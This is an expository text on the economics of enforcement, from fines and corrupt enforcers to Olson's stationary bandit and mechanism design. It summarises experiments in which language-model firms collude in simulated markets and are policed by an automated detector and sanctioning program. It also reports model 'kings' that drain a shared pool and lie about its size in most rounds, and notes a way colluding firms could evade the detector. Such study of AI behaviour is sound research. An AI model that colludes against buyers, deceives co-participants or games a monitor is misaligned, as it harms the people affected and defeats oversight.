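A harsh penalty can cost little if people obey. When everybody cooperates and the enforcer makes no mistakes, nobody is punished and the group pays only for monitoring. Polinsky and Shavell use this argument to defend the threat of prison for breaking a clear standard, because the state has no prisoners to keep if the threat persuades everyone to meet the standard. However, the enforcer must keep looking for offences even when it finds none, so that people keep believing the threat.

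If everyone cooperates and *q* is above zero, everyone the enforcer punishes is innocent and punished by mistake. An enforcer that realised this might want to stop punishing, but if it did, members would have no reason to keep cooperating.

### What an offender can lose

Nobody can pay a fine larger than their total wealth, *w*, so fines can make cooperation dominant only when *p* − *q* is greater than *g*/*w*. For someone who owns 5 and gains 1 by defecting, *p* − *q* must be more than 0.2. The last row of the table fails this test, as does a policy of catching very few defectors and imposing enormous fines on them.

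Polinsky and Shavell use this limit to explain why states imprison people for theft and violence. Police in the United States made an arrest in only about 14 per cent of burglaries, and people who commit such crimes tend to own very little, so they could not pay a large enough fine. But Polinsky and Shavell also think that governments often keep fines low when offenders could pay more. In 1995 the American tax authorities audited 1.7 per cent of individual returns, and people found to have wrongly underpaid usually owed the missing tax plus a 20 per cent penalty. Evading a dollar of tax therefore cost about two cents on average. If audits were the only deterrent, a risk-neutral evader would have to pay about 59 dollars when caught for each dollar withheld before evasion stopped being worthwhile.

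Very large penalties have other drawbacks. A kidnapper who already faces the maximum penalty has no further legal reason not to kill his victim. Preserving that incentive, which Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence, requires lighter penalties for lesser offences. Becker adds that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict, in which case raising *F* lowers *p*.

The condition also assumes that the enforcer knows whom to punish. If nobody can connect an act with the person who did it, *p* is zero. If an offender can return under a new identity, he loses only what the old identity was worth to him and what the new one costs. If an account costs 1 to replace, a fine of 1,000 on it is in effect a fine of 1. The enforcer can solve this problem by requiring a deposit before anyone takes part. When *p* − *q* is 0.5 and *g* is 1, a deposit of a little more than 2 is enough if the offender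 forfeits all of it.

### An automated enforcer in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested an automated enforcer on firms run by language models. In their Cournot market, two firms each chose how much to produce of two products, and prices fell as total output rose. The researchers prompted the models to maximise long-run profit and showed them the market's history, but did not let them talk to each other. Lin and colleagues (2024) had found that such firms tend to divide the market, with each specialising in a different product.

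The enforcer has three parts:

- **A public rule graph.** The graph lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm in good standing can receive a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, and there are routes back to good standing.
- **A detector, called the Oracle.** This is an ordinary program, not a language model. It compares market data with fixed thresholds and opens a case when output is too concentrated or specialised, when firms change their output together, or when their quantities stay too similar for too long.
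- **A sanctioning program, called the Controller.** It can impose only the penalties in the graph, and it records every step in a permanent log. Fines take 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for several rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose these settings in pilot runs and then fixed them, unlike in work where a planner learns which incentives to set. They compared three regimes: a market with the enforcer, a market without rules, and a market where the prompt only prohibited collusion and warned that somebody might be monitoring. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of themselves and against each of the others, which makes six configurations. Each configuration had 15 runs per regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

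The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their levels in the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Automated enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforcer lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition did not reliably lower it. The tier fell from 3.2 to 2.4 when Grok-4 Fast played itself but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 when GPT-5 Mini played itself.

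The Controller often had to carry out its threat. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs. The penalties may have been too small to deter, or the models may have had to experience them before they responded. Some of the firms it acted against may also have been innocent. The researchers set the thresholds to keep false alarms low, but their deterrence condition has no term for false alarms. It requires only that the chance of a sanction times its size be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding.

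The result is also less impressive than it looks, because the Oracle and the collusion scale both rely on concentration and specialisation. The enforcer punished firms for dividing the market by product, and the researchers then measured whether the firms had stopped dividing it. Two firms that split both products evenly but held back output in each could charge buyers a monopoly price and still get a low collusion score. Profits did fall, but partly because of the fines.

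The enforcer also sent each firm a notice every round with its current status and advice to diversify across products. No regime had notices without fines, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of the advice.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) provides some evidence that penalties work without such advice. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices in a repeated market, and a program deducted from each copy's profit the chance of detection times its accumulated overcharge. The models saw only the reduced profit, and their written plans contained no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, prices averaged 0.57 without regulation, 0.24 with a warning in the prompt and 0.08 with the penalty. These figures come from only seven runs per treatment,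 with a prompt that encouraged high prices. The program deducted the average penalty in every period, so the experiment doesn't show how models would respond to a large fine they rarely have to pay.

Neither experiment shows that the firms had anything like an agreement. Members of a cartel keep to their arrangement because the others would punish them for leaving. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) therefore tests directly for this threat of punishment instead of inferring collusion from market outcomes. If a detector uses only outcomes, firms that specialise for their own reasons may be fined, which raises *q*.

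The simulated firms also had fixed identities. In a real market, a firm that could register under a new name after each warning would never reach the first fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point to a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues (2025) to give AI agents permanent cryptographic identities, which would make it harder to switch names.

### Whose cooperation to protect

The two firms in the Cournot market face a social dilemma. Both earn more if each stays out of the other's product, but each may be tempted to enter it. When the firms cooperate, buyers pay higher prices, but this loss does not appear in the firms' payoffs because buyers are not players. The enforcer therefore has to punish cooperation. The average penalty must be at least R − P, the firms' full gain from cooperating, to make colluding no better than competing.

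An enforcer working for the firms could use the same equipment to fine whichever of them broke the cartel. Output alone also doesn't show whether cooperation is harmful or useful. Fishing boats that keep to a quota reduce supply and raise the price of fish, as a cartel does, but they may also be preserving the stock. Idowu and colleagues (2026), whose survey of measures against collusion Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues draw on, list how to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation among the open problems. The enforcer's designer has to make this distinction before setting any thresholds, which for the fishing boats means deciding how to weigh today's fish prices against future catches.

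## What keeps the enforcer honest

The calculations so far assume that the enforcer will fine every defector he catches and will not use the same power to rob cooperators. Hobbes needs both assumptions too, because his sovereign promises the subjects nothing and has nobody above him.

An enforcer with interests of his own can fail in three ways. He may be idle, because watching and punishing people takes time and effort. He may be corrupt and let offenders buy their way out of punishment. Or he may be predatory and take what cooperators have produced. A remedy for one failure can make another worse. For example, giving an enforcer more reason to use his power can reduce idleness but encourage predation.

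### Idle and corrupt enforcers

An inspector who draws a fixed salary, and whom nobody checks, does best by not inspecting. Suppose he keeps the fines instead. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, let the fine for defecting be 4 and let each inspection cost him 0.5. If everyone cooperates, he loses 0.5 with every inspection, so he stops inspecting. The players then start to defect, and inspecting becomes profitable again. In equilibrium, he inspects each player a quarter of the time and each player defects an eighth of the time. At these rates, the players do equally well by cooperating or defecting, and the inspector does equally well whether or not he inspects. Paying him by results therefore gives him a reason to inspect but cannot end defection, since he would have no income if it did. It also gives him a reason to fine innocent people.

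Suppose that an enforcer catches every defector and is supposed to fine each one 2, but the money goes to the treasury. Imposing the fine earns him nothing, and the offender would pay up to 2 to avoid it, so both can gain from a bribe. If they settle on 1.5, cooperation is still dominant, because the bribe costs more than the 1 a player gains by defecting. But the enforcer earns nothing from cooperators, so he does better by selling permission to defect for 0.9 in advance. A player whose partner cooperates then gets 3.1 by buying permission and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the figures are 0.1 and 0. Both players therefore buy permission and defect. The enforcer collects 1.8, and each player ends up with 0.1 instead of the 1 they would have had without an enforcer.

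### When robbery pays

The same two players produce 6 a round between them when a ruler enforces cooperation and 2 when nobody does. Suppose that the ruler takes *t* a round for himself and could seize all 6 at any time, but that he would never collect anything again if he did. With a discount factor of δ, his future is worth *t*/(1 − δ), so he refrains if

*t*/(1 − δ) ≥ 6, or δ ≥ 1 − *t*/6.

| Ruler takes each round | Subjects keep | Ruler refrains if δ is at least |
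|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/3 |

A ruler who collects a low tax is more tempted to steal than one who collects a high tax, because he has less future income to lose. Subjects can give him more reason to hold back by letting him take more, but if he takes 4 a round they keep only 2, which is what they would have without him. If his discount factor is below 1/3, no tax can both restrain him and leave them better off than they would be without him.

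The discount factor includes the chance that the ruler will still be in power. If he values next year at 95 per cent of this year but has a 15 per cent chance of losing office before then, his δ is about 0.81, and a tax of 1 no longer restrains him. A threat to remove him therefore helps only if it depends on whether he robs people, because a ruler who expects to lose power anyway has little reason not to rob them first.

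The table also assumes that seizure ends all later revenue. If the subjects would soon go back to work and pay him again, he has less to lose. With a tax of 1, robbery gains him 5 at once, so he would regret it only if he lost more than five rounds of revenue, however patient he was. He might also keep his soldiers after cooperation breaks down and take the 2 that his subjects still produce. He then refrains from robbery only if *t* is at least 6 − 4δ. A ruler who takes 4 now refrains only if his discount factor is at least 1/2, and one who takes 2 or less will rob his subjects however patient he is.

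### The stationary bandit

Mancur Olson, an economist who studied why large groups fail to act in their common interest, thought that most governments began with rulers of this kind. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he says that nobody has ever found a large society that obtained peace through an agreement among its members. His example is Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. Feng taxed his subjects heavily, but he also used his army to suppress roving bandits, and most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits.

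A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect to be robbed of everything produce little. If the bandit settles down and keeps other thieves out, he gains more by taking only part of what people produce, so that they keep producing. Olson calls him a stationary bandit, and his stake in what his subjects produce an encompassing interest. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

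This gives the ruler some reason to act, but less than his subjects would like. If he receives a third of the national income, he stops spending on public goods once another unit of spending would add less than three units to that income. In the two-player dilemma, a ruler who takes a third of all output gains 1.33 a round when enforcement raises output from 2 to 6. If enforcement costs him 2 a round, he will not provide it, even though it would raise total output by 4.

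The ruler will set the tax as high as is profitable. In the two-player dilemma, that is close to 4, since the players keep cooperating as long as they do slightly better than they would alone. Olson's subjects can also respond to heavier taxes by working less, so the ruler stops raising taxes once another increase would reduce revenue. Olson thinks this leaves them better off than under anarchy. They would do better still under a majority that also earns its living in the market. If revenue peaks at a tax rate of one third, the last dollar collected shrinks national income by three dollars. That costs the ruler one dollar in lost taxes, so he breaks even. A majority that earns a third of the national income also loses a dollar of its own earnings, so it chooses a lower tax.

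All this assumes a patient ruler. Olson points out that an autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield that year. In the extreme case, he behaves like a roving bandit again. Subjects therefore have a selfish reason to wish the king a long life, and a ruler who expects his son to succeed him has a reason to think further ahead. An autocrat cannot reassure his subjects by promising to respect their property, because he can overrule any judge who might hold him to the promise. Olson found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had always respected their subjects' property and contracts.

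An encompassing interest does even less to restrain the ruler's officials. A typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity, so by Olson's reasoning it has no incentive to stop seeking favours until society loses a hundred times what the lobby gains. A tax inspector's share of national income is far smaller, so he loses practically nothing from the damage his bribes do.

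### Who guards the guards?

Someone therefore has to watch the inspector, and someone else has to watch that person. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the problem in a joke about husbands who put their wives under guard. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) asks whether the chain of guards must go on for ever.

Hurwicz begins by distinguishing the game the rules describe, which includes only legal actions, from the "true game" people actually play, which also includes illegal ones such as taking a bribe. He objects when economists call a Nash equilibrium self-enforcing, because they usually consider only legal actions. The penalty matrix in the prisoner's dilemma also leaves out illegal actions. A fine of 2 makes cooperation dominant as long as nobody can buy permission to defect for 0.9.

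The economist Kaushik Basu similarly argues that officials are players too. A law requiring an officer to fine defectors does not change what he gains or loses by fining them. He will fine them if he expects his superior to dismiss him otherwise, but the superior also needs a reason to dismiss him. The same law can therefore be enforced in one country and not in another, depending on whether people expect officials to enforce it.

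Hurwicz thinks the chain can end, and suggests several ways:

- **Devices.** Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The Controller program that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built to fine colluding firms works in a similar way. Neither takes bribes, but whoever maintains them can switch them off.
- **Honest people with power.** Hurwicz calls them intervenors. They would not break the rules themselves and can stop lower officials from doing so, so one at the top is enough to end the chain. He admits that they may be rare. People also have to recognise them, and a dishonest candidate for the post will try to look like one.
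- **A circle.** One guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third.
- **Voters.** Citizens can vote out supervisors who tolerate corrupt police, although the same police have power over them.

The circle works if being watched is enough to make a guard behave, as Hurwicz assumes. But if all three guards agree to share the treasure, nobody is left to report them. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials eventually broke up the scheme with a sting operation. He thinks they did it to advance their careers and avoid blame, so they did not have to be unusually honest. But they could expect a career benefit only because someone outside the scheme would reward them for exposing it.

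### Subjects who act together

Voters and subjects can be that outside party, but they face their own dilemma because each person would rather leave the work and danger to others, as with founding a state. Olson thinks this is why people don't overthrow an autocrat merely because they would be better off without him.

The political scientist Barry Weingast is more hopeful. He thinks the main restraint on a ruler is that citizens coordinate against him when he oversteps his limits. Suppose a ruler normally takes 1 a round, leaving each of his two subjects with 2.5, and then tries to seize everything. Each subject who resists loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both take part. If both resist, each ends up with 1.5. If only one resists, he also loses the 2.5 and ends up with −1. Anyone who gives in gets 0. This is a stag hunt, in which each subject will resist if he thinks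 the other is more than 40 per cent likely to do so. A ruler who expects both to resist will not try to seize everything.

The ruler may do better by robbing only one of the two subjects. The other then keeps his 2.5 and would lose 1 by helping his neighbour, but he may still help if he fears being next. Suppose resistance would stop the ruler for good, but if the robbery succeeded, he would rob one of the two, picked at random, in every later round. Helping is then worthwhile if the subject's discount factor is at least 4/9, so the arrangement now depends on the subjects' patience as well as the ruler's.

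It also requires them to agree on what counts as overstepping. If one would resist a tax of 1.5 and the other would put up with anything below 3, neither can count on the other. A published limit on taxes can help even though the ruler could ignore it, because each subject then knows when the other is likely to resist. Olson's account of England after 1689 fits this. No faction was strong enough to rule alone after the civil wars, so the leaders agreed on a parliament that included them all and protected themselves from one another with independent courts and a Bill of Rights.

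An enforcer who is idle, takes bribes or steals harms others without bearing the harm himself, which economists call an externality. A stationary bandit bears part of the harm because it reduces the taxes he collects. The other answers mostly shift the problem to a guard, voter or neighbour, who must now go to some trouble for other people's benefit. This new problem can be easier if it is a stag hunt, where people will cooperate as long as they are confident that the others will too. That advantage disappears in a large population. If a revolt of a million people will succeed with or without any one of them, each of them does better by staying at home.

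### Kings in the laboratory

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) studied what people do when they can take from others who cannot stop them. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), which later repeated the experiment with language models, describes the design. The 280 participants played once each, in groups of four. In one version, each group owned $120 in common, and each member could take up to $30. Members received a third of what they took and a quarter of what the group left. Taking a dollar therefore earned a member about 8 cents and cost the other three 75 cents in total.

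In some groups, one member was a boss, who moved last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same $30 limit. In others, the last mover was a king, who could take everything that was left. The experiment also included versions with the same payoffs in which each member started with $30 of his own and decided how much to contribute to a group fund.

According to Borah, the average king took $18.16 from the common pool but only $0.63 from the contributed fund. A king who cared only about money would have emptied either one. The common pool always held at least $30 when the king moved, so the average king took far less than all of it. These averages may, however, combine kings who took nothing with others who took a great deal.

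*Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2012) found that groups of equals did about as well contributing to a fund as taking from a pool. When one member had more power, groups did significantly worse in the taking version. People who care a fixed amount about others would behave the same way in both versions, so the difference suggests that people reciprocate. A king may feel that he owes something to people who gave up their own money, and less to people who only left some in the pool. *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024) reports that unequal power also does harm in repeated games.

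### Language models as kings

Borah's simulation, SovSim, turns the common pool into a renewable resource. Four copies of the same language model draw on a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round the remaining money doubles, up to the original $120, but if less than $12 is left the pool collapses. The group can therefore take $60 a round without shrinking the pool. The payoffs are the same as in the human experiment, and each model receives the rules, its role and a history of earlier rounds.

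Eleven models each played five runs in four conditions. Each figure below is the average share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Condition | Power of the last mover | Runs in which the pool survived |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | None, since all four move together | 95% |
| Boss | Sees the others' choices, may take up to $30 | 65% |
| King | Sees the others' choices, may take everything left | 27% |
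| King who may lie | Also tells the others how large the pool is | 13% |

With an ordinary king, seven of the eleven models lost the pool in every run, while GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept it in every run. GPT-5 was among the seven, though it never lost the pool among equals or with a boss. When Borah renamed the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A", the two models he tested this way behaved much as before, so they were probably not just acting out stories about kings.

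Across the eleven models, the share of the remaining pool that the king took correlated at −0.86 with the number of rounds the pool lasted. This is less informative than it sounds, because a king who takes nearly everything ends the game at once, so part of the correlation follows from the rules. The same model also played all four roles, so a greedy king may have had greedy peasants. Some peasants emptied much of the pool before the king acted. Copies of o3 reasoned that he would take whatever they left, so each took the maximum of $30. Olson's account of roving bandits predicts this, since people have no reason to leave money they expect to lose.

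The kings who seized the pool did not act like Olson's rational bandit. If each peasant takes $12, the king finds $84. If he takes $24, the pool recovers fully and he earns $23 a round, whereas taking all $84 earns him $28 once. Restraint earns more if his discount factor is at least 5/28, or about 0.18, and much more with 11 rounds to go. A GPT-4o-mini king nevertheless took $72 out of $78 in the first round, after comparing only the payoffs for that round. Yet when Borah tested the six models separately on whether to take the money now or preserve the pool, they chose correctly at least 92 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's kings did act like Olson's bandit, taking modest amounts until round 11 and then about $75 in the last round, when they had no future revenue to protect.

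In the six models whose announcements Borah analysed, kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, mostly by making it look smaller. Their instructions allowed them to announce any amount. Lying got them a larger share, but Borah found no clear sign that it made the pool collapse sooner.

The boss's limit made more difference. In the same six models, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. Borah compares the limit to Ostrom's graduated sanctions, penalties that grow heavier for worse offences. But the program prevents the boss from taking too much, so nobody has to punish him. In a real fishery, somebody would have to enforce the limit against the boss, and somebody would have to monitor that person too.

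Five runs are also very few. One run changes a model's survival rate by 20 percentage points. Borah set the models to produce their most likely answer each time, so all five runs often ended in the same round.

SovSim tests predation rather than enforcement, because its king can take but cannot punish. He offers the peasants nothing, and he can hardly improve the preservation of the pool, because the models nearly always preserve it without him. A test of enforcement would need models that exhaust the pool when left alone and a king who can fine those who take too much. The king could then use the fines to protect the pool, sell exemptions from them, or impose none and take for himself.

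## Mechanism design and the information an enforcer lacks

An honest enforcer can still make people worse off if he doesn't know what to make them do. In the prisoner's dilemma he knows that both players should cooperate, and any large enough fine for defecting will make them do so. Officials in a city with a smog problem have a harder task, because they want only the drivers who could easily walk or cycle to stop driving, and they can't tell who these drivers are.

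### Taxing the harm

The city could charge drivers for the harm they do and let each decide whether the trip is worth it. Economists call such charges Pigouvian taxes, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed them in 1920.

Suppose a factory sells its product for 12 a unit. Making *x* units costs it *x*²/2, and its waste does another *x*²/2 of damage to a fishery downstream. Left alone, the factory makes 12 units and earns 72, the fishery loses 72, and the two together gain nothing. Their total is highest at 6 units, where the factory earns 54 and the fishery loses 18. At that level, extra output does damage at a rate of 6 a unit, so a tax of 6 a unit makes the factory stop there.

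A Pigouvian tax equals the harm done, as does Polinsky and Shavell's best fine when the enforcer catches every offender, so it can be larger than deterrence requires. In the five-player public goods game, the tax is 1.2 for each unit withheld, which is the total loss to the other four players, although any tax above 0.7 would make people contribute.

To set the rate at 6, the regulator has to know both the factory's costs and the fishery's damage. Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, objects that a regulator who knows this much could simply order the factory to make 6 units. This is a little too strong, because a regulator who knows only the damage can charge *x*²/2 for *x* units, and the factory will choose 6 by itself. But he still has to learn the damage, which the fishery has a reason to exaggerate, to get cleaner water, and the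 factory has a reason to understate. If the factory admits to only half the damage and the regulator taxes it on that basis, it makes 8 units, and the joint total falls from 36 to 32.

### What a mechanism is

Auctions and voting rules are mechanisms, because each turns people's reports into an outcome, and sometimes payments, by a rule fixed in advance. People who design mechanisms want selfish agents to reveal what only they know, or to act on it as the designer would wish. They usually look for four properties:

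- **Efficiency:** the mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total value.
- **Incentive compatibility:** reporting truthfully, or taking the intended action, is each agent's best choice. In the strong version, truth is a dominant strategy. In a weaker version, it is best only if the others are truthful too.
- **Participation:** each agent does at least as well inside the scheme as outside it.
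- **Budget balance:** the payments sum to zero, so the scheme neither burns money nor needs a subsidy.

Hobbes wanted to show why people need an enforcer. Mechanism designers usually assume there is one and ask which rules it should enforce when people have private information. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) describes the designer in the classical theory as someone like a government or a seller, who controls the rules of the interaction. Hurwicz, who shared the Nobel prize for laying the foundations of this theory, did ask what keeps the enforcer honest.

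Baumann and colleagues use the term "mechanism design" more broadly, to cover the police and the courts as well as their own planner, which learns the right incentives.

### The Clarke mechanism

In 1971 Edward Clarke described a mechanism that makes people tell the truth about what a public good is worth to them. Three farmers, A, B and C, are considering a flood wall that costs 90 and would protect all of them. They have agreed to split the cost equally. Each reports his net value, what the wall is worth to him minus his share of 30, and they build the wall if the reports add up to more than zero.

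Each farmer may also have to pay a tax. To calculate it, the organiser checks whether the decision would have been different without that farmer's report. If so, the farmer is pivotal and pays what the others lose because of the change. Otherwise, he pays nothing.

| | Value | Net value | Others' total net value | Tax | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 45 | 15 | −5 | 5 | 10 |
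| C | 5 | −25 | 35 | 0 | −25 |
| Group | 100 | 10 | | 15 | −5 |

The net values add up to 10, so they build the wall. Without A, the total would be −10, and B and C would not build. A's report therefore costs B and C a total of 10, so he pays a tax of 10. B pays 5 for the same reason. C's report doesn't change the decision, so he pays no tax.

No farmer can gain by lying. A can stop the wall by reporting less than 10, but he would then lose a wall that leaves him 10 better off after tax. Reporting more than 20 doesn't change his tax, which depends only on what B and C report. C could stop the wall by reporting less than −35, but he would then be pivotal and owe a tax of 35 to avoid a loss of 25.

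In general, let *v* be a farmer's true net value and *s* the sum of the others' reports. If *s* is negative, he gets *v* + *s* with the wall and 0 without it. If *s* is positive, he gets *v* with the wall and −*s* without it, because he would have to pay for blocking it. In both cases the wall makes him better off by *v* + *s*, so he wants it exactly when *v* + *s* is positive. Reporting *v* gets him that result, whatever the others report.

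The tax is Pigouvian because each farmer pays for the harm his report does to the others. The organiser calculates it from the reports and needs no other information. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the same rule for auctions, where each buyer pays what the other buyers lose because he takes part. If one item is for sale, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid.

The rule protects only against people who lie individually. A and B can escape their taxes together if each reports a net value of 100, because neither is then pivotal, and they save 15 between them. Truthful reports can also be very long. Monderer and Tennenholtz note that a bidder for *m* different goods may have to report a value for each of the 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible bundles, which is more than a million numbers for 20 goods.

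C has a more basic complaint, because he must pay 30 for a wall that is worth 5 to him. If he could leave the scheme beforehand, A and B would pay 45 each, which is still worthwhile for them jointly. C would then get the wall for nothing and end up with 5 instead of −25. The organiser therefore needs the power to make C pay, but doesn't need to know what the wall is worth to C.

The wall is worth 10 more than it costs, but A and B pay 15 in taxes between them. If the organiser burns this money, the three farmers are 5 worse off overall than they would be with no wall and no taxes. Their loss would be the same if he gave the money to strangers.

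Giving the tax money back to the farmers gives them a reason to lie. Suppose each gets a third. If C truthfully reports −25, he gets back 5. If he reports −34, the wall still goes ahead, but A's tax rises to 19 and B's to 14, so C gets back 11.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no refund can solve this problem in general. They assumed that a unit of money is worth the same to a person whatever else happens, and that people's values for the project can be any number. Under these assumptions, no mechanism can make truth-telling a dominant strategy while always choosing the efficient outcome and balancing the budget.

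A case with two people shows why. Let their net values for the project be *a* and *b*, so the project should go ahead when *a* + *b* is positive. Green and Laffont proved that, to make truth-telling a dominant strategy, the mechanism must pay each person the other's net value if the project goes ahead, plus an amount that his own report cannot affect. Before these extra amounts, the payments add up to the project's total gain, which is *a* + *b* if it goes ahead and 0 otherwise. To balance the budget, the extra amounts must cancel this gain for every *a* and *b*. But one extra amount depends only on *a* and the other only on *b*, so raising *a* from −1 to 1 would have to change the gain by the same amount whatever *b* is. Instead, the gain rises from 0 to 2 if *b* is 1 and stays at 0 if *b* is −1.

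The budget may still balance in particular cases. If C's net value were −10, nobody would be pivotal and the farmers would keep the whole gain of 25. Mechanisms that require only a weaker kind of incentive can also do better. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard designed one in 1977 that reaches an efficient level of a public good in Nash equilibrium.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a different theorem in 1983, about one seller and one buyer of a single item. Each knows his own value for the item but only the probabilities of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, vary continuously and come from overlapping ranges, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. Under these conditions, no mechanism can make the two trade exactly when the buyer values the item more while also giving both a reason to take part whatever their values and using no outside money. This holds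 even if reporting one's value truthfully has to be the best choice only on average and only when the other person is truthful.

Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Under Clarke's rule, the buyer would pay the seller's value and the seller would receive the buyer's value, so somebody else would have to supply the whole gain from trade, which averages about 17 for each pair who meet. Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism lets them trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's, and it loses about 16 per cent of the possible gain. The problem disappears if the ranges do not overlap. For example, if the seller's value is always below 40 and the buyer's is always above 60, both will always accept a fixed price of 50.

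This result depends on the right to refuse. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that efficiency and a balanced budget are compatible with the weaker kind of truth-telling if nobody can opt out. In their scheme, each person receives the average benefit that his report brings to the others, and the others pay for it. A sovereign who can compel people to take part can therefore reach efficient outcomes that voluntary bargaining cannot, though some of the people he compels will be worse off.

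### Letting the affected parties set the price

Varian's compensation mechanism is for cases where the parties know the damage but the regulator doesn't. The factory and the fishery first each announce a tax per unit of output. The factory then decides how much to make, pays the tax that the fishery announced, and pays a penalty if the two announcements differ. The fishery receives compensation at the rate that the factory announced.

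Each side sets the price that the other faces. The factory's announcement affects its own payoff only through the penalty, so it wants to match the fishery's. The fishery wants more output if its compensation for another unit exceeds the damage, and less if the damage is greater. It can get either by changing its announcement, which sets the factory's tax. Suppose both announce 8. The factory then makes 4 units. The fishery receives 8 per unit, but a little more output would do damage at a rate of only 4 per unit, so the fishery lowers its announcement to raise output. The announcements are stable only when both are 6.

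With a tax of 6, the factory makes 6 units and pays 36, all of which goes to the fishery. Each ends up with 18. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, although there are other Nash equilibria. Varian also shows that the parties can reach it by trial and error if they play repeatedly. The factory copies the fishery's last announcement, and the fishery adjusts its own in small steps. In that case neither has to know the other's costs.

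This regulator needs to know much less than Pigou's, but his budget balances only when the announcements match. If the factory announces 10 and the fishery 0, the factory makes 12 units and pays no tax, and the regulator owes the fishery 120. The two firms could share this money, so Varian recommends a penalty large enough to make collusion unprofitable. The regulator also needs power over the factory, which earned 72 before regulation and would not voluntarily accept 18.

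Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested a simpler, related mechanism in which players offer to pay each other to cooperate. They found encouraging support for it and some evidence that people's tastes for cooperation and equity also matter.

### Promises that cost nothing to keep

Monderer and Tennenholtz consider someone with even less power, who can only promise to pay players for particular outcomes. The players believe the promise, but this person cannot change the rules, forbid anything or collect a fine.

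In their example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A user alone on the fast one gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much. The outsider, who wants them to choose different providers, promises user 1 a bonus of 10 if both choose the fast one, and user 2 a bonus of 10 if both choose the slow one. Choosing the fast provider is now dominant for user 1, who gets 13 instead of 4 if user 2 also chooses it, and 6 instead of 2 otherwise. The slow provider is likewise dominant for user 2. They therefore choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing.

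A *k*-implementation is a set of promised payments that leads rational players to a desired outcome and never costs more than *k* when they reach it. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that players avoid dominated strategies, and prove that the minimum cost of implementing a single outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. Nobody can gain this way in a Nash equilibrium, so implementing one costs nothing.

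Mutual cooperation therefore costs the outsider the players' total greed, and fear adds nothing to that cost. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the outsider can promise 2 to any hunter whose partner deserts him. Hunting the stag is then dominant, so nobody deserts and the outsider pays nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has a greed of 1, so the outsider has to pay 2 a round to produce a joint gain of 4. In the public goods game with five players, each has a greed of 14, so full contribution would cost the outsider 70 but make the group only 50 richer.

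The players must also be unable to exploit the promises by colluding. In the example with the two providers, both users could choose the fast one, collect the bonus and share 16 instead of 10. They can't do this if they can't make binding agreements, which is the usual assumption in a social dilemma.

Private information is a harder problem, because it can prevent an outsider from making the desired actions dominant however much money he has. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe a game in which a player should choose one action after one private signal and a different action after another. To make the first choice dominant, the outsider would have to pay at least 7 more for the first action than for the second. To make the second dominant, he would have to pay at least 1 more for the second action than for the first. He can't do both because he sees the action but not the signal.

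### A mechanism in the laboratory

Josef Falkinger proposed a mechanism for public goods in 1996 that requires little information. The government compares each person's contribution with the average of the others, then subsidises those who give more than that average and taxes those who give less. The differences add up to zero, so the taxes pay for the subsidies and the budget always balances.

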